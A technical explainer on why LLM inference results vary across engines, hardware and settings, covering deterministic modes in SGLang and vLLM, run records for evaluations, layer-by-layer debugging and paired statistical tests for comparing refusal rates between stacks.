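This neural-network calculation uses the signed right shift whose result C still leaves to each compiler. Suppose the total `acc` is −24 and the scale is 3/16, so b is 3 and c is 4. The exact answer is −4.5. The program computes −72, adds 8 to get −64, and shifts that right by four places. An arithmetic shift gives −4, but a logical shift gives 268,435,452, which an engine that limits its results to the 8-bit range would turn into 127, the largest positive value.

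A team would notice a logical shift immediately, because every negative total would become a large positive one and the model would write nonsense. Practically all compilers use the arithmetic shift anyway. A difference in how libraries round halves is easier to miss. The line of code above rounds −4.5 up to −4, while a library that rounds halves away from zero returns −5. A `static_assert` on the shift passes in both cases. The libraries' developers chose different rounding rules, and only comparing the libraries' outputs or source code would reveal this.

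Chen found a similar problem on graphics processors, where the scales are usually floating-point numbers. Chen ran 8-bit versions of two Qwen3 models in vLLM and replaced only the kernel for integer matrix multiplication, keeping the chip, prompts and all other settings the same. With the smaller model, none of the 64 texts was identical under the two kernels. In a separate check, each kernel reproduced its own texts exactly after a restart.

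The integer sums can't be the cause, because they can't overflow. No product in these models exceeds 16,256 and the longest sum has 12,288 terms, so a total can't exceed about 200 million, and a 32-bit integer holds up to 2.1 billion. Both kernels therefore reach the same total in any order. The "alibi" in Chen's title refers to this.

The remaining possible cause is the scaling. There are two scales, one for the incoming numbers and one for the weights, and a kernel can multiply the total by each in turn or multiply the scales together first. Suppose the total is 111, the scales are 0.115 and 0.113, and the machine rounds each result to three significant digits. Multiplying in turn gives 12.8 and then 1.45. Multiplying the scales first gives 0.0130 and then 1.44.

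Chen fed identical integers to both kernels for every layer. The outputs differed in 188 of the smaller model's 196 layers, but only in about five of every million numbers, and never by more than one BF16 step. Chen then rounded all the weight scales to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it normally causes no rounding, and the order of the multiplications no longer matters. With these scales the two kernels produced identical texts on all 8 prompts for the smaller model and all 16 for the larger one, which traces the earlier differences to the order of the multiplications. Chen didn't test how the changed scales affect the quality of the answers.

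In the same study, Chen measured how often such tiny differences change the model's preferred next token. Chen gave both kernels the same text and compared their preferences at each position, so that an early disagreement could not change the text that followed. The kernels disagreed at 769 of 16,384 positions (4.7%). The rate was 34% in the tenth of positions where the two leading logits were closest, and there were no disagreements where the gap exceeded about 9. The prompts were Wikipedia passages, which a model can continue in many reasonable ways, so near-ties were probably more common than they would be in a mathematical problem.

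The rate of 4.7% is far above the illustrative 1 in 10,000. At this rate, if flips were independent, only about 5% of texts would still agree after 64 tokens. Within a single kernel, the top-ranked token changed even more often, at 8.6% of positions, when the engine processed a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token. An evaluator who checks a model by replaying stored answers therefore does not repeat the calculation that produced them.

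FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that many newer chips support, lacks the advantage of integers. When Chen compared two FP8 kernels, 8% of the outputs differed for sums of 512 terms and 53% for sums of 32,768. In the integer comparison, the share stayed at a few per million whatever the length of the sum. Even an integer-quantized model computes attention and normalisation in floating point. With the power-of-two scales in place, SGLang and vLLM produced the same text for only one prompt in eight.

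## Fixing and recording the inference stack

An operator who wants repeatable answers must first decide what has to stay the same, because stricter targets take more resources to meet. The main options are identical bits on every stack, identical output from one stack under any load, and equal results on average.

### Choosing a target

If every stack computed the same bits from the same tokens and settings, an evaluation on one stack would hold for all the others, and an auditor could check a company's answers by recomputing them on different machines. *IsoMoE* (2026) describes two lines of research towards this goal: running the same kernels on all hardware, and reproducing the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores on an ordinary processor. Both methods are likely to run slowly, since engineers usually write the fastest kernels for one kind of chip.

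Engineers usually use "deterministic inference" to mean identical output from one stack. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define it exactly in *Vosti*. They fix the weights, the number formats and everything else about the platform and software that can affect a value. Two requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state, such as a random seed, must then produce logits with the same bits at every output position that both reach. This is enough to debug an engine, or to replay a worrying answer months later. The definition doesn't require the logits to be right, so an engine that adds a second beginning-of-sequence token to every prompt can still satisfy it.

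Benchmark scores often only need to be equal on average, which takes more runs. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of sampled answers per AIME'24 question from 16 to 64, the standard deviation across configurations of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's BF16 accuracy fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Four times as many answers should only halve chance variation, so part of the drop is probably luck.

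Verma also lists stable task outcomes as a target, meaning that the wording of an output may change but the verdict on each prompt stays the same. This is usually the property that matters for a safety evaluation, but no engine setting guarantees it directly. An operator has to measure it or get it as a by-product of identical output.

### Deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

Batch-invariant kernels are the usual way to get identical output under any load. Thinking Machines Lab timed its kernels on one graphics processor with Qwen3-8B. For 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens, vLLM took 26 seconds with its default kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

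SGLang's developers then built these kernels into their engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two attention libraries, compared with 62% for the increase from 26 to 42 seconds.

The kernels alone did not make SGLang deterministic, because it also cuts long prompts into chunks. If a chunk holds 8,192 tokens and two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second. The attention kernel sums in pieces of 2,048 tokens, so the cut falls 144 tokens into a piece, and its position depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the piece size.

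Random sampling needed a change too, because PyTorch's standard function can draw different tokens when the batch changes. SGLang's replacement picks the token i with the highest value of

zᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engine computes from the seed with a hash function. This noise, called Gumbel noise, ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The same logits and seed always give the same token, so a test can be repeatable at a temperature above 0.

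Both engines' modes work only with certain software or hardware. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three attention libraries that work with its mode, and one of them, FlashInfer, doesn't support prefix caching there. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta in late 2026. The mode supports NVIDIA chips from the A100 onwards and some AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists the models tested. An older edition of the page listed the H100 as the oldest supported chip, so an operator should check the page for the engine version in use.

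How much these modes slow inference depends heavily on traffic. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) served two models on four H100 chips under several kinds of load. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as the engine's standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. As an indication of how much variation such a mode could prevent, changing the load under SGLang's standard settings changed the model's answer on 33 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, or 2.5%.

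Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, adds much less overhead. Many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, but the engine selects among them by batch size. Detent finds the smallest set of values it must fix to make that selection independent of the batch, then tunes those values for the expected traffic. For the attention kernel of Llama 3.1 70B, three values are enough. With tuning, the time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard settings.

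If the fixed values aren't valid for a request, Detent stops the engine with an error instead of switching to another kernel. This works like a `static_assert`, except that the check happens at run time instead of compile time. An operator who retunes Detent for new traffic may get different bits, so the chosen values have to be recorded along with the engine's version.

### Checking tokens after generating them

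A deterministic mode slows down every request in a batch, even if only one needs it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415.

LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so the checker replays tokens in windows of a fixed size, whatever else the server is doing.

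With a window of four tokens, the checker starts from one token it has already confirmed and three that the fast kernels have proposed. It computes what should follow each of the four. If its results match the first proposal but not the second, LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second with the checker's token, discards the third and continues from there. It sends users only checked tokens, and it overwrites the stored intermediate results with the checker's because a rounding difference in them could change a later token.

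In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Longer windows take less computation per token to check, but each mismatch wastes more work. In one test, LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46.4% with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in one pass. Even when every request needed repeatable output, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

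This arrangement would suit a company that runs safety tests on the same servers that handle its users' traffic. But the tests would measure the checked output, while ordinary users would get the unchecked output of the fast kernels.

### Where deterministic modes still vary

Other things besides batch size change from one request to the next. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 by varying the batch, the chunks into which the engine split the prompt, and whether the start of the prompt was already in the cache. They also compared the logits from generating a reply token by token with those from reading the finished reply back in. The table shows how many pairs of logit lists matched bit for bit. FA3 is FlashAttention 3, and Triton is a language for writing kernels.

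| Model | Engine and attention kernel | Batch | Chunks | Generated or read back | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FA3 or Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
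| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

A mismatch here means that at least one bit of the logits differed, which often leaves the chosen token unchanged. Qin and colleagues treat the mismatches as limits of the modes' scope, not necessarily as bugs. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3. Still, an operator who turned on either mode for Gemma 3 4B and assumed it worked would have been wrong. Operators can check this quickly by sending a few dozen prompts alone and then in batches.

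Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that batching, chunking and caching can't change the logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200 chip, it generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's. The proof assumes that the compiler translates the kernels correctly, so a compiler bug could still break the guarantee.

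None of these guarantees extends to a different configuration. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits for identical inputs when four things stayed fixed:

- the model of graphics processor
- the software, including the CUDA toolkit, PyTorch, the engine's version and the attention kernel
- the quantization format and its kernel
- the number of processors sharing each multiplication

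A server's output can therefore change when a cloud provider moves the deployment from A100 to H100 chips or an engineer upgrades PyTorch, even if deterministic mode is working correctly.

### Changing the number of processors

When several processors share a multiplication (tensor parallelism), the engine has to add their partial sums. With two processors there is only one addition, and a + b always equals b + a in floating point, so the order can't affect the result. With four processors, the additions can happen in different orders and give different results. In 2025 LMSYS described SGLang's mode as deterministic on one or two processors but not yet on more. vLLM's mode now fixes the order for larger groups.

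That makes results repeatable on a server with four processors, but does not make them match the results from a server with two. For example, a single processor may add eight partial sums, p₁ to p₈, from left to right, while two processors compute (p₁ + … + p₄) and (p₅ + … + p₈) separately and then add the results.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, make every configuration add in the same tree:

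((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

One processor computes the whole tree, two compute half each, and four compute one pair each. The additions and their order are the same in every case.

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight processors with three batch sizes. With standard kernels, the model wrote an average of 12 different texts per question, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to 1. On four H20 processors, the full method took 22 to 63% longer than standard BF16. The tree accounted for 5 to 30 percentage points of that increase, and the researchers note that they had not yet optimised it.

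### Agreement between training and serving engines

Much of the recent demand for bit-identical results comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine, then use a separate program to recompute each token's probability and adjust the weights. The method assumes that both programs compute the same probabilities. Xin and colleagues found that with standard settings, the probabilities matched bit for bit on only 1.0 to 47.7% of tokens.

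The mismatch can ruin a training run. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model three times from the same starting point. Without any remedy, the model's scores collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical bits, but also when the lab used importance weighting, which weights each token by how far the two programs' probabilities for it differ.

Identical bits may still give a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, generating the answers on four processors while the training program computed each sum on one. The pass rate reached 0.73 with identical bits, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels alone and 0.60 with standard kernels. Xin and colleagues saw a standard run collapse while the run with Detent stayed stable. Generating the answers with Detent took only 3% longer per token.

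At least one large developer, DeepSeek, has adopted the approach. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels designed to give the same bits in pre-training, later training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". A developer with such kernels has an obvious reference stack, because it trains and serves the model with the same arithmetic. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them in another engine loses this match between training and inference.

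### FP32 arithmetic on 16-bit weights

Computing in FP32 makes rounding differences so small that they seldom change a token, although the order of addition can still vary. This helps when the chip type or processor count changes, which batch-invariant kernels don't cover.

Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast to reduce the memory that FP32 needs. It stores the weights of the matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before multiplying, so only one converted matrix has to be in memory at a time. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, or roughly a third more than BF16. It doesn't avoid FP32's slower arithmetic, because the calculation still runs entirely in FP32.

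Under LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's answers on MATH500 diverged across configurations, nearly as few as under full FP32. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars for anyone who has enough compute, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

LayerCast and the deterministic modes change the stack being tested, which is a drawback for safety evaluations. If users get answers from ordinary BF16 kernels, an FP32 evaluation is easier to repeat but tests slightly different arithmetic. An evaluator can run the deployed configuration several times to see how much its results vary, and use the repeatable one to investigate individual answers.

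### Pinned containers

A container packages a program with its libraries and most of an operating system. Building one with exact version numbers keeps an upgrade from silently changing kernels or defaults, with almost no loss of speed. For their engine comparison, Pape and colleagues used a container with Ubuntu 22.04 and Python 3.12, and they fixed the version of every engine.

Operators should identify a container by its digest, a hash of its contents, because a name such as "latest" can refer to a different container the next day. A container doesn't include the host machine's chip and driver or the other requests being served, and many containers download the model when they start. If the download refers to the model only by name, the weights or the chat template can change while the container stays the same.

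### A run record

Operators should at least record whatever they can't fix. The invented record below is for a hypothetical evaluation in which a team sends 400 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and counts the refusals.

| Field | Entry | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Four safetensors files, with the SHA-256 hash of each | A model's name can refer to several revisions |
| Tokenizer and template | Hash of each file; the test script applies the template | Engines may have their own versions |
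| Rendered tokens | Token numbers of all 400 prompts, saved in one file; each prompt has one beginning-of-sequence token | Shows exactly what the model read |
| Engine | vLLM 0.28.0, container digest, full start command, batch invariance on | Defaults change between versions |
| Kernels | FlashAttention 3, confirmed in the start-up log | The engine may choose another by itself |
| Precision | BF16 for weights, calculation and cache; no quantization | Affects how often near-ties flip |
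| Hardware | Two NVIDIA H100 80 GB, driver version 595.58 | The container doesn't include them |
| Parallelism | Each multiplication shared by both chips | Changes the order of addition |
| Caching and batching | Prefix caching off; up to 32 requests at once | Can change between two identical requests |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0, no other filters | Overrides the engine's defaults |
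| Length | Limit of 1,024 new tokens; 3 of 400 replies reached it | A cut-off reply can look like a refusal |
| Judge | Name, version and prompt of the judge model, with its own run record | The judge also runs on a stack |
| Repeat check | 50 prompts sent alone and in batches of 32, with 50 identical texts | Measures variation within the stack |
| Date | 3 December 2026, 09:10 to 09:40 UTC | Matches the run to logs and updates |
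| Results | 372 refusals; all replies and verdicts saved | Allows a comparison prompt by prompt |

The rendered tokens are the most useful entry for their size. They reflect the system prompt, the template and the tokenizer, and a second team can compare them with its own before generating any output. The comparison would show, for example, that every prompt on the second stack begins with two beginning-of-sequence tokens. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same conversation can produce different tokens the next day, and storing the template alone wouldn't preserve the input.

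A program can check much of the record before a run starts:

```python
assert hash_files(weights) == record["weights"]
assert render(prompts) == record["prompt_tokens"]
assert engine_settings() == record["settings"]
```

The last line should compare every setting the running engine reports, not only those the team chose, because a new version may introduce a setting that nobody thought to list.

Verma recommends reporting the length limit, the share of replies that reached it, the stopping rules, and the actual reply lengths, for example the median and the longest few percent. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing each item's score as well as the total. Opposite changes in item scores can cancel out in the total.

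For a hosted service, Pape and colleagues suggest recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every parameter sent and any system fingerprint the provider returns. For a router, they suggest also recording its routing policy, the provider that handled each request and whether the router retried failed requests elsewhere. They also advise repeating important evaluations of hosted models.

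### How often researchers record the stack

Pape and colleagues also surveyed how much of this information researchers publish. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 at five leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves, and checked a random sample of its classifications by hand.

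Of the 9,018 papers, 2,257 came without code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the inference engine. The other 6,761 papers linked to code or a project page, including 6,098 with a GitHub repository. About 63% of these repositories (3,860) contained a file specifying the software environment, 1,778 had code but no such file, and 460 had been deleted, were empty or held only documentation.

The 63% probably overstates how many stacks a reader could rebuild. The survey counted any list of required packages, even one without version numbers, and such lists usually omit the chip, the chat template and the sampling settings, though some papers may give those details in the text. For the 1,437 papers with neither code nor the name of an engine, a reader can't rule out the doubled token and the repetition penalty that lowered Ollama's scores.

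## Comparing two stacks you control

A team that runs both stacks on its own machines can compare them at every stage from the prompt to the final score. It should start with the early stages, which are the easiest to compare, because a difference there can explain all the later ones and often reveals its cause.

| Order | Comparison | Cost | Usual meaning of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token numbers of each prompt | Seconds, with no accelerator | A different template, tokenizer or special token |
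| 2 | Log-probabilities on one fixed text | One pass over the text on each stack | A bug or a difference in precision |
| 3 | Output of each layer | Access to both engines' internals | The difference begins in that component |
| 4 | Freely generated replies | A full run on each stack | Different settings, or rounding that flipped a token |
| 5 | Final answers or verdicts | The same run plus scoring | A difference that affects the evaluation |

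A team that finds close agreement in the second comparison can usually skip the third.

### Prompt tokens

Both stacks should feed the model exactly the same tokens, so the first comparison needs no tolerance. A script renders every prompt on both stacks and reports the first position where the two token lists differ.

The lists have to show what the model received, which may differ from what the test script sent. For example, Ollama added its extra beginning-of-sequence token after Pape and colleagues had applied the template. Many engines report how many prompt tokens they processed, so a count that is one too high reveals an extra token even if the engine doesn't return the tokens.

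A missing token can also lower a model's score. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced a drop in Gemma 3's GSM8K score on vLLM to a beginning-of-sequence token that the engine had left out.

### Log-probabilities on a fixed text

A tester gives both stacks the same finished text, such as a prompt followed by a saved reply, and records the probability each stack assigns to every token in the reply. This keeps a difference at one token from changing the text that follows. Even if the stacks assign the highest probability to different tokens at position 40, both predict position 41 from the same preceding tokens.

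The usual measure is the logarithm of the probability. For a token with logit z, it is

ℓ = z − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Raw logits are less suitable, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability but would look like a large error. Over n positions, the log-probability error between stacks A and B is the root mean square of the differences:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σₜ (ℓₜᴬ − ℓₜᴮ)² ).

An error of 0.1 means a token's probability changes by about 10%. Pape and colleagues found errors below 0.01 for most engines, with more drift in reasoning models. They calculated the error for each stack's top token, and only until the generated texts diverged. Scoring the same fixed text on both stacks also measures the error at later positions.

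The overlap of the top five tokens shows whether the stacks still consider the same candidates. If A and B are the two sets of five, the overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two identical sets give 1. If the stacks share four of their five tokens, the sets contain six different tokens in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. This measure ignores order, so two stacks can have an overlap of 1 and still produce different tokens under greedy decoding if their first and second candidates are swapped. An overlap of 0.67 may only mean that two very unlikely tokens swapped fifth and sixth place. Counting how often the top token differs is therefore also worthwhile.

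Engines often use different kernels to read a long text and to generate one token at a time. A test that only reads finished texts can miss a bug in the generation kernels. AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, written for engineers who adapt models to Amazon's AI chips, recommend testing both paths. A tester can test the generation kernels by feeding the saved reply to the engine token by token.

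vLLM's developers have two tests of this sort for comparing a newly added model with Hugging Face transformers. According to vLLM's *Unit Testing*, the stricter test requires identical text. The other requires the tokens each engine chose to be among the other's most probable candidates. Both are optional. The only test the page requires before a new model joins vLLM loads it with dummy weights, which shows that the model starts but not that its answers are right.

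### Searching layer by layer

If the prompts match but the log-probabilities don't, the next step is to find where in the model the difference begins. CRADLE, a tool that Pham and colleagues presented in 2019, did this before language models became common. It ran the same trained models on three machine-learning libraries, TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK, and where the results differed, it traced the difference back through the layers to the functions most likely to have caused it.

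Later tools generated new inputs to find more disagreements. In 2023, Deng, Meng and colleagues compared corresponding functions in different libraries. *TTrace* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared intermediate results from training spread over many chips with those of a trusted version on a single device. It found 14 silent bugs, three of them new, in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program.

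Inference engines also have many silent bugs. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), Liu, Zhong and colleagues examined five engines and concluded that testers can't rely on crashes alone to detect failures. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the study covered 929 bugs, and that over 35% of them caused wrong output or a hang rather than a crash.

Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, automates the search through the layers. One of their examples is a vLLM bug that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by nearly 30% without any warning. For each token, some of Gemma 3's layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text, called a sliding window, while others use all of it. vLLM applied the window to every layer. Its developers spent months following wrong explanations. A text shorter than the window can't reveal such a bug, so the fixed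 texts in the previous test should include some long ones.

Ekka compares a suspect engine with a reference, usually the transformers library. The two divide their work differently. For example, transformers does three separate matrix multiplications at the start of attention, while vLLM combines them into one operation. A language model therefore first matches the engines' components, then writes code that converts their outputs to the same shape.

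For each matched pair, Ekka calculates an error ratio. Let X_T be the suspect engine's output, X_R the reference's output in the same low precision, and Y_R the reference's output in FP32. The ratio is

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / ‖X_R − Y_R‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, and the program adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the low-precision reference is 0.020 away from the FP32 result and the suspect engine is 0.022 away, R is 1.1 and rounding can explain the difference. A distance of 0.100 gives an R of 5, which needs another explanation.

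Ekka looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. It ignores a spike that disappears at the next component, since this usually comes from matching two outputs wrongly. Unlike FLiT, Ekka doesn't require the tester to swap parts between the two programs, only to read their intermediate results.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 known bugs in vLLM and SGLang, allowing it three candidate components per attempt. The right component was among them in 80% of first attempts, and within five attempts for 88% of the bugs, at an average cost of about $30 per diagnosis. Ekka also diagnosed four open problems, all confirmed by the engines' developers. But it only works when a difference recurs, so it isn't suited to bugs that depend on the timing of requests. Of the 70 resolved bugs the researchers sampled, about 31% were in the engine's surrounding logic, much of which Ekka doesn't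 cover.

### Setting a tolerance

All comparisons after the first need a limit for acceptable error. AWS Neuron suggests a relative error of about 0.01 for a full model and 0.00001 for a single operation. The right limit also depends on the number format, the operation and the size of the weights. Experienced engineers can choose limits for quick tests, but for a final check the guidelines recommend measuring the error that rounding alone would cause.

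An FP32 reference gives that measurement, as in Ekka's error ratio, for which Gu and colleagues set a limit of 1.5. For correct components, the 99th percentile of the ratio was between 0.93 and 1.41, depending on the test, while the components responsible for known bugs had ratios from 3.13 to about 1,094. The gap is reassuring, but users had noticed those bugs because they did visible damage, and a milder bug could fall below 1.5.

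AWS Neuron's version pools the errors from ten different inputs. A component passes if its total error is no larger than the low-precision reference's, or if the two error distributions overlap by at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guard against outliers, the component's largest error must also stay below five times the reference's on every input, and its overall error below three times the reference's.

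The outlier rules are needed because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the log-probabilities of 999 tokens differ by 0.005 and that of one token differs by 3, which means its probability changed by a factor of about 20. The root mean square difference is 0.005 without the faulty token and 0.095 with it, so the stack would fail a test with a limit of 0.01 but pass one with a limit of 0.1. An engineer who raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 because a new kernel kept failing the test would have hidden the fault.

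A wrong constant can be just as hard to notice. The AWS Neuron guidelines mention a normalisation step that used 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵ for the small number added under the square root to prevent division by zero. If the mean square of the inputs is 0.01, the mistake changes the output by 0.045%, far less than one BF16 rounding step. If the mean square is 0.00001, the output is 35% too large. The faulty version would pass a test with a 1% tolerance on ordinary inputs, so the test should include unusually small ones. The guidelines also recommend plotting the errors, because a wrong constant produces a systematic shift rather than the scatter expected from rounding.

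The tester can also set a limit from the noise within one stack. The tester compares the reference stack with itself 19 times, changing only what varies in normal service, such as the batch size, and takes the largest error as the limit. If nothing is wrong, one more comparison of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. A second engine will often exceed this limit even without a bug, because adding numbers in a different order usually changes the results more than a rerun does. The tester therefore also needs a few comparisons across changes that should be harmless, such as a different number of chips.

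*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) builds such checks into the experiment. Kaplan had an unmodified model answer 220 prompts twice and a second model rate all the replies on a seven-point scale. The two sets' average ratings differed by 0.05 points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero, as it should. A third set of replies came from speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them without changing the probabilities, apart from rounding. A difference between this set and the others would indicate a mistake in the code, and the check exposed two such mistakes during development.

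Kaplan also included two settings already known to damage the replies, to confirm that the ratings would fall. A team comparing stacks can check its tests in the same way by adding a second beginning-of-sequence token on purpose. If all the tests still pass, the tolerance is too loose or the prompts are unsuitable.

### Changed text and changed results

Once the inputs and log-probabilities agree within the tolerance, both stacks generate replies freely. The first measure here is the position k of the first token that differs. To compare replies of different lengths, Pape and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer reply:

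S = k / max(length A, length B).

For two 1,000-token replies that first differ at token 103, S is about 0.10. Identical replies get 1.

The position at which replies diverge can hint at the cause. Rounding tends to produce divergences scattered over many positions, because it matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. If most replies diverge within the first few tokens, a difference in prompts or settings is a more likely cause. On GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B diverged from the reference as early as the 12th token under Ollama, which had both the extra token and the repetition penalty. The DeepSeek model's replies were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama than under transformers. That difference is too large and one-sided to attribute to rounding without checking the settings first.

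A difference in text between two stacks isn't evidence that their results differ. Kaplan ran one unmodified model on two machines with greedy decoding, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens. Kaplan attributes this entirely to the order in which the machines added numbers. In Verma's tests of prefix caching, many texts changed but few verdicts did.

The disagreement rate compares final answers instead of wording:

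D = (number of prompts with different final answers) / N.

The disagreement rate counts every question on which the two stacks give different answers, whether or not either answer is correct. Under Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer from the reference on 361 of 1,319 GSM8K questions (27.37%), but the net loss of correct answers was only 219.

The share of flips, meaning prompts whose judged outcome changed, must lie between these two figures. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement but not as a flip, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy. So for any pair of stacks,

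net change in score ≤ share of flips ≤ disagreement rate.

In a test with only two possible outcomes, such as refusal and compliance, the last two are equal.

### Testing whether the net change is real

Suppose a team sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to its evaluated stack and its deployed stack. The numbers here are invented.

| | Deployed stack refuses | Deployed stack complies |
|---|---|---|
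| Evaluated stack refuses | 902 | 28 |
| Evaluated stack complies | 12 | 58 |

The evaluated stack refuses 930 requests and the deployed one 914, so the refusal rate falls by 1.6 points. A simple comparison that treats the two rates as independent gives this difference a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to 3.9 points, which includes zero.

But both stacks received the same requests, and most requests are easy to refuse on either stack or hard on both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each question and then the standard error of those differences. With b flips from refusal to compliance, c flips the other way and n prompts, this is

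SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

For 28 and 12 flips, the standard error is 0.63 points, about half the earlier figure, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.8 points. The team gets this extra precision without running more prompts, provided it saved the verdict for each prompt.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 40 prompts on which the stacks disagree. If neither stack is more likely to refuse, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The question is then how often 40 tosses give at least 28 heads:

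p = [ C(40,28) + C(40,29) + … + C(40,40) ] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0083.

C(40,28) is the number of ways to choose 28 flips out of 40. If the stacks were equally safe, 28 or more of the 40 flips would be towards compliance in about one comparison in 120. If the team would also have reported a change towards more refusals, it should count both directions, which doubles the probability to 0.017.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this exact one-sided version for detecting whether a stack change has made a model worse. They provide a script that works with the LM Evaluation Harness, a common program for running benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, also makes paired comparisons from the output of such programs. Its developers used it to re-analyse a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not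 statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The coin-toss calculation requires independent prompts. Safety tests often contain several wordings of the same request, and these tend to flip together. If the 28 flips came from seven requests in four wordings each and the other 12 from three requests, the team would have only seven independent changes against three, and the probability would be 0.17 instead of 0.0083. Miller gives a formula for standard errors with grouped questions. On one reading test, the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored the grouping.

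Random sampling adds noise to the results from both stacks. Miller suggests having the model answer each question several times and comparing the averages, and advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with this averaging lets a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller.

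### Flips that cancel out

Suppose the deployed stack complies with 30 harmful requests that the evaluated stack refused, and refuses 30 others that the evaluated stack complied with. The refusal rate is the same on both stacks, and McNemar's test gives no evidence that one is safer. A report that gives only the average wouldn't show the 30 harmful requests that the deployed stack no longer refuses.

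Some flips would occur even if the stack didn't change, so the team needs to know how many. Kübler and colleagues measured this on 25,282 benchmark questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Their baseline ran in BF16 on eight H100 chips with vLLM. The last column gives the one-sided p-value from McNemar's test over all the questions.

| Change from the baseline | Flips | Change in accuracy, points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
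| None (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
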